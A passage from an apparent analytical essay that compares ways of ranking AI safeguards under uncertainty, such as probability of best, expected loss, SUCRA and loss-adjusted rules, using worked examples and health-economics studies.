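Epstein's comparison of seven treatments for varicose veins contains the same conflict. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Three of the treatments had these results at £20,000 per QALY:

| | Place by mean net benefit | Probability of best | Probability of a place in the bottom three |
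|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment D | 1st | 54% | 1% |
| Treatment C | 2nd | 4% | 15% |
| Treatment F | 4th | 33% | 27% |

Treatment F is dominated, which means another option costs less and does more good on average. F therefore can't have the highest mean at any value of λ, so it is never the right choice for a risk-neutral health service. Yet it has the second-highest probability of best when λ is £20,000 and the highest above £65,000, where a reader who picked the top curve would choose F even though D still has the highest mean. If D became unavailable, a reader who relied on probability of best would replace it with F, although C would have the higher mean.

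Epstein recommends showing all the rank probabilities and offers a rule for ordering some of the options without knowing the decision maker's attitude to risk. If one option is at least as likely as another to rank first, at least as likely to rank in the top two, and so on for every rank, a decision maker should "unambiguously" prefer it. This rule puts D ahead of every other treatment and C ahead of the standard treatment, as do the means.

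The rule fails for safeguards A and B. With only these two on the list and λ = 1, B has an 80% probability of finishing first and A has 20%, and both are certain to finish in the top two. B therefore meets the condition, but it is a gamble that averages 3.6, while A offers a certain 4, so a developer would have to like risk to prefer B.

Epstein's rule borrows the idea of first-order stochastic dominance, which normally applies to the amounts a decision maker cares about. Used properly, the test is whether B is at least as likely as A to reach every level of net benefit. B fails because A is certain to reach 4 and B has only an 80% chance. An option that passes this stricter test always has at least as high a mean as its rival. In *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature and found nine methods, including a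 plot of this kind.

Adding "no safeguard" to the list happens to stop B from meeting Epstein's condition. B ranks last in the bad state, so its probability of ranking in the top two falls to 80%, while A's is 100%. It would be odd if a developer should unambiguously prefer B only when "no safeguard" is left off the list.

### The same curve for small and large stakes

In *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis*, Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007) object that very different distributions of cost and effect can produce the same acceptability curve. An option that costs more than its rival and does less good loses at every λ, so making it much worse doesn't change the curve. Multiplying an option's extra cost and extra effect by ten doesn't change the curve either, because their ratio stays the same.

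Safeguard B costs more than A in the bad state and averts less harm, so the first part of the objection applies to it. In the table below, only the harm that A averts in the bad state changes, with λ = 1 and no other options.

| Harm A averts in the bad state | B's probability of best | Mean net benefit of A | Mean net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 3.6 |
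| 500 | 80% | 103 | 3.6 |

B's acceptability curve is the same in all three rows at every λ, but B is the better choice in the first row, slightly worse in the second and far worse in the third. For AI safeguards, the third row is the most worrying, because the harm in the worst scenarios may be very large and very hard to estimate. An analyst could increase the estimate of that harm a hundredfold without changing the curve.

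The acceptability frontier deals with part of the problem because it marks the option with the highest mean. At λ = 1, that is B in the first row and A in the other two. But the frontier's height is 20% in both the second and third rows, so it still doesn't show how much is at stake.

Groot Koerkamp and colleagues think these drawbacks are serious enough to justify rethinking the use of the curves. They prefer to report confidence or credible intervals for an intervention's net benefit, along with the value of further research. For a choice between two safeguards, the interval should be for the difference in net benefit, because separate intervals leave out the correlation between the two. In the original example, that difference runs from −6 to +1. A risk-averse reader would see the downside in that interval but not in "80% likely to be best".

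### How similar options split the probability

Probability of best also depends on which options the analyst includes. Suppose that B's supplier offers five versions that differ only in small details, such as the wording of a refusal. All five have almost the same net benefit, and in the good state each is equally likely to be slightly ahead. B's 80% is therefore split equally among them, giving each version a 16% probability of best. Safeguard A still has 20%, so it is now the option most likely to be best, even though neither safeguard has changed.

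At λ = 1 the new favourite, A, happens to have the highest mean. At λ = 10 the probabilities are the same, so A is still the favourite, but it averages 49 while each version of B averages about 54. The other ranks don't make this clearer. With "no safeguard" also on the list, A finishes first of seven in 20% of draws and sixth in the other 80%.

Someone who wanted A to win could exploit this by listing more versions of B, and four would be enough for a tie. One defence is to add up the probabilities within each family and report an 80% probability that some version of B is best. This works when the families are clear, but many safeguards have a continuous setting instead of a few distinct versions. A misuse classifier might block every request with a suspicion score above 0.5, 0.51 or 0.505, and the analyst has to decide how many of these thresholds to compare.

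O'Mahony and van Rosmalen (2011), in *How Cost-Effectiveness Acceptability Curves Vary with the Number of Treatment Strategies Compared*, studied this problem with a hypothetical treatment that doctors could give at any dose. When the uncertainty about each dose was independent, adding more doses pushed every curve towards zero. When it was perfectly correlated, each dose had a probability of 100% over the range of λ where it was best and zero elsewhere, and this range shrank to a spike as the number of doses grew. In the more realistic case where neighbouring doses are more closely correlated than distant ones, some curves started at 100% but eventually fell towards zero as well. The height of the curves is therefore partly arbitrary unless there is an objective reason to compare a particular number of doses.

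Real studies can have enough options for this to matter. Wolff and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of 37 breast cancer screening strategies, made up of three screening intervals for each of twelve age ranges, plus no screening. One of the strategies with the highest mean net benefit had a probability of best below 20%, but the second-best option was never more than €250 behind. Many of the strategies were nearly as good as each other, and an acceptability curve counts only how often each one is best. Expected loss averages the size of the shortfalls, so a strategy that often falls just short of the best can still do well on it.

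When the leading safeguard has a low probability of being best, the developer therefore needs to know why. If it has dozens of close substitutes, choosing the wrong one may hardly matter, and the developer can reasonably pick the one that is easiest to install. The probability could be just as low with a single, very different rival, but then choosing the wrong one could be a serious mistake.

### Why a barely tested safeguard can come first

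An option can also gain probability of best simply because nobody has studied it much. Suppose two well-tested safeguards each have a mean net benefit of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while a new one has a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 5. If the three are independent, the new safeguard has about a 42% probability of being best, and each of the others has about 29%. The new safeguard is also the worst of the three about half the time. Its wide distribution puts it first or last in most draws, and probability of best counts only the draws in which it comes first.

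Davies and Galla (2020), in *Degree irregularity and rank probability bias in network meta-analysis*, measured this effect in simulations. Network meta-analysis combines trials that compare different treatments, so that analysts can rank treatments that no trial has tested against each other. Davies and Galla simulated four equally effective treatments, so each should have had a 25% chance of every rank. They generated and analysed trial results with 25 patients per group, 1,000 times for each arrangement of trials. In one arrangement, they compared the first treatment with the other three in 1, 5 and 15 trials respectively. The analysis gave the least-studied treatment too high a probability of being best and of being worst, and gave the most-studied treatment too low a probability of both. These errors were associated with differences in the precision of the estimated treatment effects,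 which had no matching bias themselves.

If we really know little about a safeguard, a high chance that it is best and a high chance that it is worst may both be fair descriptions of our ignorance rather than bias. But Davies and Galla, as analysts often do, used very wide priors, which treat enormous effects in either direction as plausible before any data are collected. Developers usually know more than these priors assume, because they have seen how earlier safeguards turned out.

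*Agreement between ranking metrics in network meta-analysis* (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2020) includes a network of nine options for preventing heart disease by lowering blood pressure. Only one study connected "conventional therapy" to the other options, and the 95% confidence interval for the therapy's effect on deaths ran from a reduction of about four fifths to more than a tripling. Conventional therapy ranked first by probability of best, although it was only joint third by estimated effect. When the researchers treated the study as very precise without changing its result, conventional therapy dropped to third by probability of best.

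Chiocchia and colleagues also reanalysed 232 published networks and found that such large differences in precision were rare. In the typical network, the ranking by probability of best had a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking by estimated effect. This is less reassuring for AI safeguards than for medicine, where a treatment normally goes through trials before anyone includes it in a comparison. A developer may have millions of logged requests for its current classifier and only a few days of red-team results for the proposed replacement, so large differences in precision could be common.

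A new safeguard's estimated mean benefit can also mislead when there is little evidence. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, considers an innovation that costs $10,000. The prior for its benefit is centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100,000. If a study estimates the benefit with a standard error of $10,000, the innovation is worth adopting when the estimate exceeds $10,100. If the standard error is $100,000, the estimate has to exceed $20,000, because the prior pulls a noisier estimate further towards zero.

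The same kind of prior can remove the new safeguard's lead. Suppose the 9.5 is a raw test result with a standard error of 5, and earlier safeguards of its type had true net benefits averaging 8, with a standard deviation of 2. Combining the two gives the new safeguard a mean of about 8.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.9. Its probability of best falls from 42% to about 12%, which moves it from first to last of the three safeguards.

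Despite these figures, the new safeguard may be worth a limited trial, especially if the developer can remove it easily and would learn a lot from using it. Davies and Galla's results suggest directing tests at the least-studied options. They started with 21 trials, of which 19 compared the same two treatments, and simulated adding ten more. Adding the ten to that comparison barely reduced the total error in the rank probabilities, from 1.74 to 1.73 on their scale. Using them to compare the two least-studied treatments with each other cut it to 0.16.

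## Which summaries show how much a wrong choice would cost?

In each draw of the uncertain inputs, one option has the highest net benefit and the others fall short of it by some amount. An option's expected loss is its average shortfall over all the draws:

expected loss of j = mean of (highest NB in the draw − NB_j).

At λ = 1 in the invented example, safeguard B has the highest net benefit in the good state (5), and safeguard A has the highest in the bad state (4).

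| | Loss in good state (80%) | Loss in bad state (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Safeguard B | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| No safeguard | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |

Bilcke and Beutels (2022), in *Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty*, express expected loss as the probability that an option isn't the best multiplied by its average shortfall when it isn't. Suppose safeguard A has an 80% chance of falling short, by an average of 1, and safeguard B has a 20% chance of falling short, by an average of 6. A's expected loss is then 0.8 and B's is 1.2, so A has the lower expected loss even though B is more likely to be the best.

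Expected loss always puts options in the same order as mean net benefit, because it can also be written as

expected loss of j = (mean of the highest NB in each draw) − (mean NB of j).

The first term is the same for every option. Here it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, and subtracting the mean net benefits of 4, 3.6 and 0 gives the losses in the table. Expected loss therefore ranks the options in the same order as mean net benefit, so a developer that only wants to know which safeguard to choose learns nothing new from it.

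The new information is the size of the stake. When the harm that A averts in the bad state rose from 1 to 5 to 500, B's acceptability curve stayed the same. The expected losses at λ = 1 are very different:

| Harm A averts in the bad state | B's probability of best | Expected loss of A | Expected loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 80% | 0.8 | 100.2 |

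Expected loss also changes little when near-copies of an option are added. If B's supplier offers five almost identical versions, each has only a 16% probability of being best, but each still has an expected loss of about 1.2.

Expected losses still depend on how the safeguards' results are correlated. In the earlier comparison of an established filter with two new monitoring systems, the expected losses are about 3.0 for the filter and 3.5 and 3.6 for the monitoring systems if the two systems' results are independent. If both rely on the same untested technique, the losses fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 2.4. The order and the gaps stay the same, but an analyst who gets the correlation wrong will misstate the size of the losses.

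### When is a study worth its cost?

A developer that could learn the state before choosing would pick B in the good state and A in the bad one, and average 4.8. If it chose now, it would pick A and get 4. The difference of 0.8 is the value of perfect information. It equals A's expected loss because A is the best choice on current evidence.

A risk-neutral developer should never pay more than 0.8 for a study of which state holds. Even a study priced below 0.8 may not be worthwhile, because real studies give imperfect information. Suppose a red-team test gives the right answer 90% of the time in either state. A "good" result raises the probability of the good state to about 97%, so the developer should choose B. A "bad" result lowers it to about 31%, so the developer should choose A. The average net benefit is then 4.6, so the test is worth 0.6. A test that is right 70% of the time is worth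 only 0.2, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a "good" result would only make B as good as A. At a price of 0.3, the developer should buy the 90% test and refuse the 70% one.

The ceiling also depends on how long and how widely people will use the answer. If the costs and benefits recur for two years but the study takes up the first year, it can improve only the second year's choice, so the ceiling is 0.8 instead of 1.6. A developer that expects to replace its safeguards soon therefore has less reason to study them. If 20 developers face the same choice and the same unknown state, the answer is worth up to 16 to them together, and they could reasonably share the cost of a study that none would buy alone.

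Large uncertainty about a safeguard's effect doesn't always make a study valuable. When λ is 0.4, A is the best option whether B averts 7 units of harm or none. Learning which is true wouldn't change the choice, so the value of perfect information is zero.

These calculations are only as reliable as the model behind them. An analyst who never thought of the bad state would calculate an expected loss of zero for B and see no reason to test it.

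### The expected loss curve

Expected loss depends on λ, so analysts can plot a curve for each option, as they do for probability of best. In the example, the curves pass through these points:

| λ | No safeguard | A | B | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5/3 | 9.2 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 64.2 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

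At each λ, the option with the highest mean net benefit has the lowest expected loss curve, and the height of that curve is the value of perfect information. The curves for A and B cross at λ = 5/3, where the option with the highest mean net benefit switches between them. The acceptability curves are flat, so they don't show this switch.

Losses in money tend to grow with λ because each unit of harm is valued more highly. Dividing the losses by λ converts them to units of harm. In those units, the value of perfect information is 0.8 at λ = 1, 1.12 at λ = 5/3 and 1.02 at λ = 10. It is highest at λ = 5/3, where the developer is indifferent between A and B.

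Eckermann and Willan (2011), in *Presenting evidence and summary measures to best inform societal decisions*, prefer expected loss curves to the acceptability frontier for risk-neutral decisions. The frontier's height doesn't show why an option has the highest mean. At λ = 1, the frontier gives A's probability of being best as 20%, while the loss curves show that A's expected loss is 0.4 lower than B's and that better information could be worth up to 0.8.

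Bilcke and Beutels show how much this can matter in practice. They compare four policies for typhoid vaccination in Nepal, using 2,000 draws of 24 uncertain inputs. Benefits are in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which count years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. At $250 per DALY averted, three of the policies have these results:

| | Probability of best | Average loss when not best |
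|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 70.6% | over $58 million |
| Routine vaccination plus a catch-up campaign to age 15 | 21.95% | not needed here |
| Routine vaccination plus a catch-up campaign to age 5 | 7.25% | $15.8 million |

The campaign to age 5 has the lowest expected loss, $14.6 million, although it is almost certainly not the best policy. Not vaccinating is much less likely to be the wrong choice, but its expected loss is about $17 million because it is so expensive when it is wrong.

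The acceptability curves are also misleading about where the uncertainty matters most. At $700 per DALY, neither of the two leading policies reaches 50%, so the choice looks less certain than at $250. But the value of perfect information is below $10 million at $750, compared with $14.6 million at $250. Bilcke and Beutels also calculate the value of learning one input at a time. At $250, learning the probability that a typhoid patient goes to hospital would be worth up to $10 million, more than learning any other single input. A developer could use the same calculation to decide whether to study how often attackers succeed or how much damage they do.

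Some safeguards avert several kinds of harm, so analysts need a separate willingness to pay (λ) for each. *Better Informing Decision Making with Multiple Outcomes Cost-Effectiveness Analysis under Uncertainty* compares a care service called PEACH with usual care in this way. PEACH cost more, and it did better on time spent at home but worse on the share of patients who died at home. An analyst could have made either service look better by considering only one outcome. Plotting expected loss against both values of λ shows which combinations favour each service.

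### Does SUCRA solve the problem?

Medical statisticians often summarise rank probabilities with SUCRA, the surface under the cumulative ranking curve. For T options,

SUCRA_j = [P(j in top 1) + P(j in top 2) + … + P(j in top T − 1)] ÷ (T − 1).

An option that is certain to come first scores 1, and one that is certain to come last scores 0. In the example at λ = 1:

| | Probability of first place | Probability of top two | SUCRA | Mean rank |
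|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard B | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Safeguard A | 20% | 100% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| No safeguard | 0% | 20% | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Salanti, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the treatment hierarchy question in network meta-analysis*, interpret SUCRA as the share of competitors that an option beats. SUCRA gives the same information as the mean rank, which equals T − (T − 1) × SUCRA, where T is the number of options.

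SUCRA ranks B ahead of A, although A has the higher mean net benefit, because it gives every step in the ranking the same weight, however much the decision maker gains or loses by it. B finishes one place above A in the good state and two places below it in the bad state, so its average lead is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 places. In net benefit, B is 0.4 behind A on average, because it loses by 6 in the bad state. SUCRA in effect treats that loss of 6 as a loss of 2, which nothing in the developer's preferences justifies.

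The weights also depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the analyst adds three weak blocklists with net benefits of 1, 2 and 3 in both states. They are never the best option, so they don't affect expected loss or probability of best. But they all rank above B in the bad state, so B falls to sixth place there. A's SUCRA is now 0.84 and B's is still 0.8, so adding the weak blocklists has put A ahead of B.

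SUCRA does have an advantage over probability of best, because imprecise estimates affect it less. Salanti and colleagues consider four treatments whose estimated effects all have a standard deviation of 1, then increase the standard deviation for the worst one. The worst treatment overtakes the second-best on probability of best by the time its standard deviation reaches 2, but it doesn't do so on SUCRA until about 7.5.

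The two measures disagree in a recent comparison of exercise programmes for post-traumatic stress disorder. Eun and Yoo (2026), in *Exercise Interventions for PTSD*, combined 11 trials with 754 participants and got these results:

| | Probability of best | SUCRA | Estimated effect against active control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance exercise | 47.9% | 0.685 | −0.32 (−1.32 to 0.68) |
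| Yoga | 40.4% | 0.809 | −0.32 (−0.73 to 0.08) |

A negative effect means fewer symptoms. The two estimates are the same to two decimal places, so the rankings differ because the estimate for resistance exercise, which comes from a single trial, is much less precise. If the programmes also cost the same, their expected losses would be about equal, and a risk-neutral person would have no reason to prefer either on the present evidence.

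The researchers then widened the definition of exercise and added two more programmes. Mindful stretching ranked first, with a 75.7% probability of best and a SUCRA of 0.922, even though the interval for its effect included zero. Yoga's probability of best fell to 2.8%, although its estimated effect stayed at −0.32. Eun and Yoo had very low confidence in every comparison between programmes. They recommend choosing a programme by patients' preferences, safety and practicality instead of by rank.

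Salanti and colleagues defend ranking measures by arguing that each correctly answers a different question, and that researchers cause confusion by not saying which one they are asking. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, reply that anyone can invent more questions, so what matters is which question a decision maker should ask. They point out that nobody has proposed a theory in which choosing by SUCRA or probability of best would be optimal. This reply is convincing for choosing a safeguard, because a developer has little reason to care what share of the alternatives a safeguard beats.

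In practice, ranking by SUCRA may still lead to recommendations similar to those based on the mean. Ades and colleagues reanalysed ten comparisons from NICE guidelines, with between 5 and 41 treatments each. They counted how many treatments qualified for recommendation under a rule based on the mean, then took the same number from the top of the SUCRA and probability-of-best rankings. The SUCRA ranking gave the same set of treatments as the rule in all ten comparisons, and the probability-of-best ranking did so in six.

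### How certain is the whole order?

The exact order of a list of safeguards sorted by SUCRA may be very unlikely, even though the list looks like a statement about the whole ranking. Suppose the order of three filters is equally likely to be X, Z, Y or Y, X, Z. Their mean ranks are 1.5 for X, 2 for Y and 2.5 for Z, so SUCRA puts them in the order X, Y, Z, which never occurs. *Visualizing Joint Ranking Distributions in Network Meta-Analysis with Hammock Plots* (2026) reports a similar result with real treatments, where none of the orders from the ranking measures it examined matched any of the three most probable complete orders. Its plots show each complete order with its probability, so readers can check how well the evidence supports the published one.

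*Precision of Treatment Hierarchy* proposes a single number for how certain a ranking is, which analysts can also calculate for a subset of the options, such as the top three. Readers could use it to spot a fragile ranking, but not to judge whether the differences between the options are large enough to matter.

Another approach is to report only the parts of the order that are fairly certain. Barrientos, Page and Lin (2022), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Treatment Ranking in Network Meta-Analysis*, start with the most probable relation between each pair of treatments, which may be a tie. They then remove the least certain relations and calculate the probability that the remaining ones are all true. In the running example, the full order (B, then A, then no safeguard) has a probability of 80%. Removing both statements about B leaves only "A is better than no safeguard", which is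 certain.

Using one probability for all the statements together guards against being misled by a lucky result. Barrientos and colleagues imagine ten useless treatments, each with a 15.9% chance of appearing to have an effect of at least 1. The chance that at least one will appear to is 82.2%. A developer that tests ten new filters and reports only the one that scores best has the same problem.

### Which displays stay legible with many options?

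Wolff and colleagues, whose reanalysis of breast cancer screening appeared in the last section, applied nine displays to three models. The models had 3, 37 and 108 strategies according to the results table, but the methods section gives 5 for the smallest model.

| Display | What it plots | Ease of interpretation | Legibility with 3 | With 37 | With 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability curves and frontier | Probability of best | Good | Good | Average | Bad |
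| Expected loss curves | Expected loss | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Expected benefit plot | Mean net benefit and 95% interval | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Net benefit density plot | Distribution of net benefit | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Incremental benefit density plot | Distribution of lead or shortfall | Bad | Good | Average | Bad |
| Stochastic dominance plot | Cumulative distribution of net benefit | Average | Good | Average | Bad |
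| Incremental benefit curve | Cumulative distribution of lead or shortfall | Average | Good | Average | Average |
| Return-risk plot | Mean and standard deviation of net benefit | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Cumulative rankogram | Probability of reaching each rank or better | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Only the expected loss curves did well in every column. The return-risk plot stayed legible because each strategy is a single point, but it assumes normally distributed net benefits and would hide safeguard B's lopsided risk. Wolff and colleagues preferred the incremental benefit curve when λ is fixed. This curve shows how far an option leads the runner-up when it is best and how far it trails the winner when it isn't. For B, it would show an 80% chance of leading by 1 and a 20% chance of trailing by 6.

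The scores for ease of interpretation deserve little weight because they are the five authors' own ratings, from 1 to 10, of statements such as "This figure will help me in making a decision". Experts in the field may find a loss curve much easier to understand than a manager or regulator would.

The authors thought decision makers need both expected loss and probability of best, so they combined the two in a heat map. One version plots the expected loss curves and colours them by probability of best, which makes it easy to find a strategy that is rarely the best but never has a high expected loss. Colour can then no longer identify the strategies, so the curves need labels. When there were many strategies, nearly all the curves also had the same colour, because none had a high probability of being best.

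### Ignoring differences too small to matter

Wolff and colleagues relaxed the definition of "best" to spread out the colours, counting a strategy as best in a draw if its net benefit was at least 99.95% of the highest. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. A percentage is also awkward for safeguards, because it depends on what the analyst includes in net benefit. Adding the same large sum to every option's net benefit wouldn't change the differences between options, but it would bring more of them within 0.05% of the best.

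Counting a safeguard as good enough when it is within a fixed margin of the best avoids this problem, though the result can depend heavily on the margin. At λ = 1, with a margin of 0.9, B is good enough in 80% of draws and A in 20%. With a margin of 1, A is good enough in every draw, while B remains at 80%. The developer should therefore set the margin before seeing the results, for example at the cost of switching safeguards.

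Curteis, Wigle and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking of treatments in network meta-analysis*, build minimum important differences into probability of best and SUCRA. *Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (2024) also starts from an explicit criterion for preferring one treatment to another. For antidepressants, its method was more cautious than the usual measures about little-studied drugs with large but imprecise effects. For blood pressure drugs, all the approaches gave the same ranking.

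Ades and colleagues apply the margin to the mean instead. Their risk-neutral rule recommends every option whose mean is at least as good as a reference option's and within a margin of the best mean. In the ten NICE comparisons, it recommended between 2 and 14 treatments. Such a shortlist would suit a regulator that wants to accept any of several good safeguards and let developers choose.

By contrast, the GRADE Working Group, which develops methods for rating medical evidence, has a rule based on probability. It promotes a treatment when there is a high probability, such as 97.5%, that it beats another by the minimum difference. In the later rounds, the rule can favour poorly studied treatments, because it is hard to show that anything beats them by enough. It recommended between 0 and 24 treatments, and in three of the ten comparisons it left out the treatment with the highest mean.

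### Rules for risk-averse decision makers

Expected loss isn't a measure of risk aversion, since it always leads to the same choice as the mean. Ades and colleagues use it to build a rule that does penalise uncertainty, which they call loss-adjusted expected value. It has two conditions:

mean(L) − mean of max(0, −L) ≥ 0,

mean(D) + mean of max(0, D − M) ≤ M.

L is an option's lead over the reference, D is its shortfall against the best option, and M is the margin. The best option has the highest value on the left-hand side of the first condition.

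At λ = 1, with no safeguard as the reference, A scores 4 on the first condition. B has a mean lead of 3.6 and a 20% chance of being 2 worse than no safeguard, so it scores 3.6 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.2. With a margin of 1, the risk-neutral rule recommends both, because B's mean is 0.4 below A's. The loss-adjusted rule adds a penalty of 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1 for the 20% chance that B is 6 worse than A. This raises B's shortfall to 1.4, so the rule excludes B.

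The penalty is usually mild. For a normally distributed lead with a mean of 1, the standard deviation has to reach about 3.6 before the loss-adjusted rule ranks the reference higher. In the ten NICE comparisons, the rule recommended up to three fewer treatments than the risk-neutral rule. *Decision Rules for Multi-Treatment Recommendations Based on Net Monetary Benefit* (Wang, Davies and colleagues, 2026) extended the rules from treatment effects to net benefit and applied them to a hypothetical example and three cost-effectiveness models. The loss-adjusted rule again recommended the same treatments or fewer, but the results were sensitive to the margin.

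Ades and colleagues argue that when two options have equal means, a valid ranking must put the less uncertain one first. Of the methods they compared on 25 hypothetical treatments with normal distributions, only their own reliably did this. A risk-neutral developer has no reason to accept this requirement. Even for a risk-averse developer, it can favor the wrong option when the distributions are skewed.

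At λ = 10, a developer that fears the bad state might prefer A's certain 49 to B's gamble on 68 or −2. The loss-adjusted rule is intended for cautious decision makers, but it ranks B first, with a score of 53.6, because B is only slightly worse than no safeguard in the bad state. With a margin of 10, the risk-neutral rule would recommend both safeguards, since A's mean is only 5 below B's. The loss-adjusted rule adds a penalty of 0.8 × (19 − 10) = 7.2 to that shortfall, and it recommends only B because A's total of 12.2 exceeds the margin.

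Eckermann and Willan advise analysts to show somewhat risk-averse decision makers the trade-off between the option with the highest mean and any option with a higher probability of being best. They would calculate those probabilities by comparing two options at a time, so that other options don't distort them. This doesn't help here either, because at λ = 1 it would present B as a possible alternative to A, although B has a lower mean and all the risk.

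A more direct method, which economists call expected utility, is to decide how bad each outcome would be and then take the average. For example, a developer might count each unit of shortfall below a net benefit of 20 three times. B's −2 is 22 units below 20, so it would count as 20 − 66 = −46, and B's average at λ = 10 would fall from 54 to 45.2. A's average would stay at 49, making A the better choice. The weights are hard to choose, and medicine offers limited guidance. In *Cost-Effectiveness Risk-Aversion Curves*, Elbasha (2022) compares expected utility with other ways to adjust for risk and observes that attitudes to risk in medical decisions have attracted little research.

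## How should safeguards that work together be ranked?

The rankings so far have assumed that the developer adopts one option and rejects the rest. That suits a choice between two settings of the same filter, but most developers run several safeguards at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques have flaws and that layering them can protect much better. A developer adding layers needs to know which combination to run, so it should compare packages of safeguards.

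Suppose the developer in the running example can now install A and B together. The package costs 3 and averts 8.5 units of harm in the good state and 5 in the bad one. At λ = 1, the results are:

| | Net benefit, good state | Net benefit, bad state | Mean net benefit | Probability of best without the package | Probability of best with the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.5 | 2 | 4.8 | not listed | 80% |
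| Safeguard A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Safeguard B | 5 | −2 | 3.6 | 80% | 0% |
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Listing the package takes B's probability of best from 80% to zero, although B itself hasn't changed. A reader who crossed B off for that reason would also lose the package, which is the best option, because B is half of it. B alone had the highest mean net benefit above λ = 5/3 before the package was listed, but now it doesn't have the highest mean at any λ.

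*Cost-effectiveness of interventions for increasing the possession of functioning smoke alarms* compares usual care with six programmes that combine education, free or cheap equipment, fitting and home inspections. At a threshold of £50,000 per QALY, education alone had a 0.1% probability of being best, while education plus equipment had 68.7%. Adding fitting and inspections to education plus equipment would cost about £3.5 million per QALY.

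### Why separate benefits don't add up

In the good state, A averts 5 units of harm alone and B averts 7, but together they avert 8.5 instead of 12. This would happen if there were 10 units of harm, A stopped half of them, and B stopped 70% of whatever reached it. A would leave 5 units, and B would stop 3.5 of those. B therefore averts twice as much harm for a developer with no safeguards as for one that already has A.

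A developer that evaluated the two safeguards separately and added their mean net benefits would expect 7.6 from installing both, when the true figure is 4.8. At λ = 1, this error doesn't change the decision, because installing both is still the best choice. At λ = 0.5, it would lead the developer to install both, because A has a mean net benefit of 1.5 and B has 0.8. The developer should install A alone, because the two together yield only 0.9.

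Dakin and Gray (2018), in *Decision Making for Healthcare Resource Allocation*, give the example of statins and blood pressure drugs, which each cut the rate of cardiovascular events by a percentage. Evaluated separately, statins cost £13,541 per QALY and blood pressure drugs cost £16,119, so a health service that pays up to £20,000 per QALY would provide both. But adding blood pressure drugs to statins costs £54,760 per QALY, because the statins have already removed part of the risk, so statins alone are the best choice at that limit.

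Some measures are worth more together than apart. Dakin and Gray mention tests that show whether a drug will suit a patient, which do no good if nobody then prescribes the drug. Similarly, software that flags suspicious accounts averts little harm unless someone acts on the flags. Costs can interact too, since vetting customers may reduce the number of flagged accounts that staff must be paid to review.

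*Which interactions matter in economic evaluations?* (Dakin and Gray, 2020) reviewed 40 economic evaluations of trials that tested treatments both singly and together. Sixteen gave enough detail to measure the interactions between treatments. A third of these interactions were larger than the effect of at least one of the treatments alone, but only one changed which treatment to adopt. Most of the trials combined just two treatments, so this is limited reassurance for a developer with a dozen safeguards.

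### How much is another layer worth?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes people for recommending extra layers of safeguards without estimating the value of each one. The usual calculation multiplies the layers' failure rates. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. But if 1% of attacks use a method that defeats all ten, the probability is at least 1%, a hundred million times higher.

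Safeguards built from similar AI models may well share failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them gave less than half the expected gain in reliability. The programs were not safeguards, but the result gives developers reason to worry about building a classifier and a monitor from the same model.

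The analyst should therefore treat overlap as another uncertain input. In the good state, A and B together could avert as few as 7 units, if A stops only attacks that B would stop anyway, or as many as all 10. At λ = 1, the package must avert more than 7.5 units to have a higher mean net benefit than A alone.

A package that hedges between two states can have the highest mean net benefit without ever ranking first. If this package averted 7.8, its net benefit would be 4.8 in the good state and 2 in the bad one. Its mean would be 4.24, the highest of the four options, but it would have no chance of ranking first because B would be ahead in the good state and A in the bad one.

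### Stochastic league tables

Calculating net benefit requires a willingness to pay, λ, but a developer may have a clearer idea of its budget. Health planners with a fixed budget can use a league table, which lists interventions in order of cost per unit of health, lowest first. Planners fund interventions in that order until the money runs out, as Marseille, Larson and colleagues (2014) explain in *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions*.

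*Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* compares this to a shortcut for the knapsack problem, which is to fit the most valuable items into a limited space. The shortcut can fail. In the running example with a budget of 2, A comes first because it costs only 0.2 per unit of harm averted, but buying it leaves too little money for B. Spending the whole budget on B would avert 5.6 units on average instead of 5.

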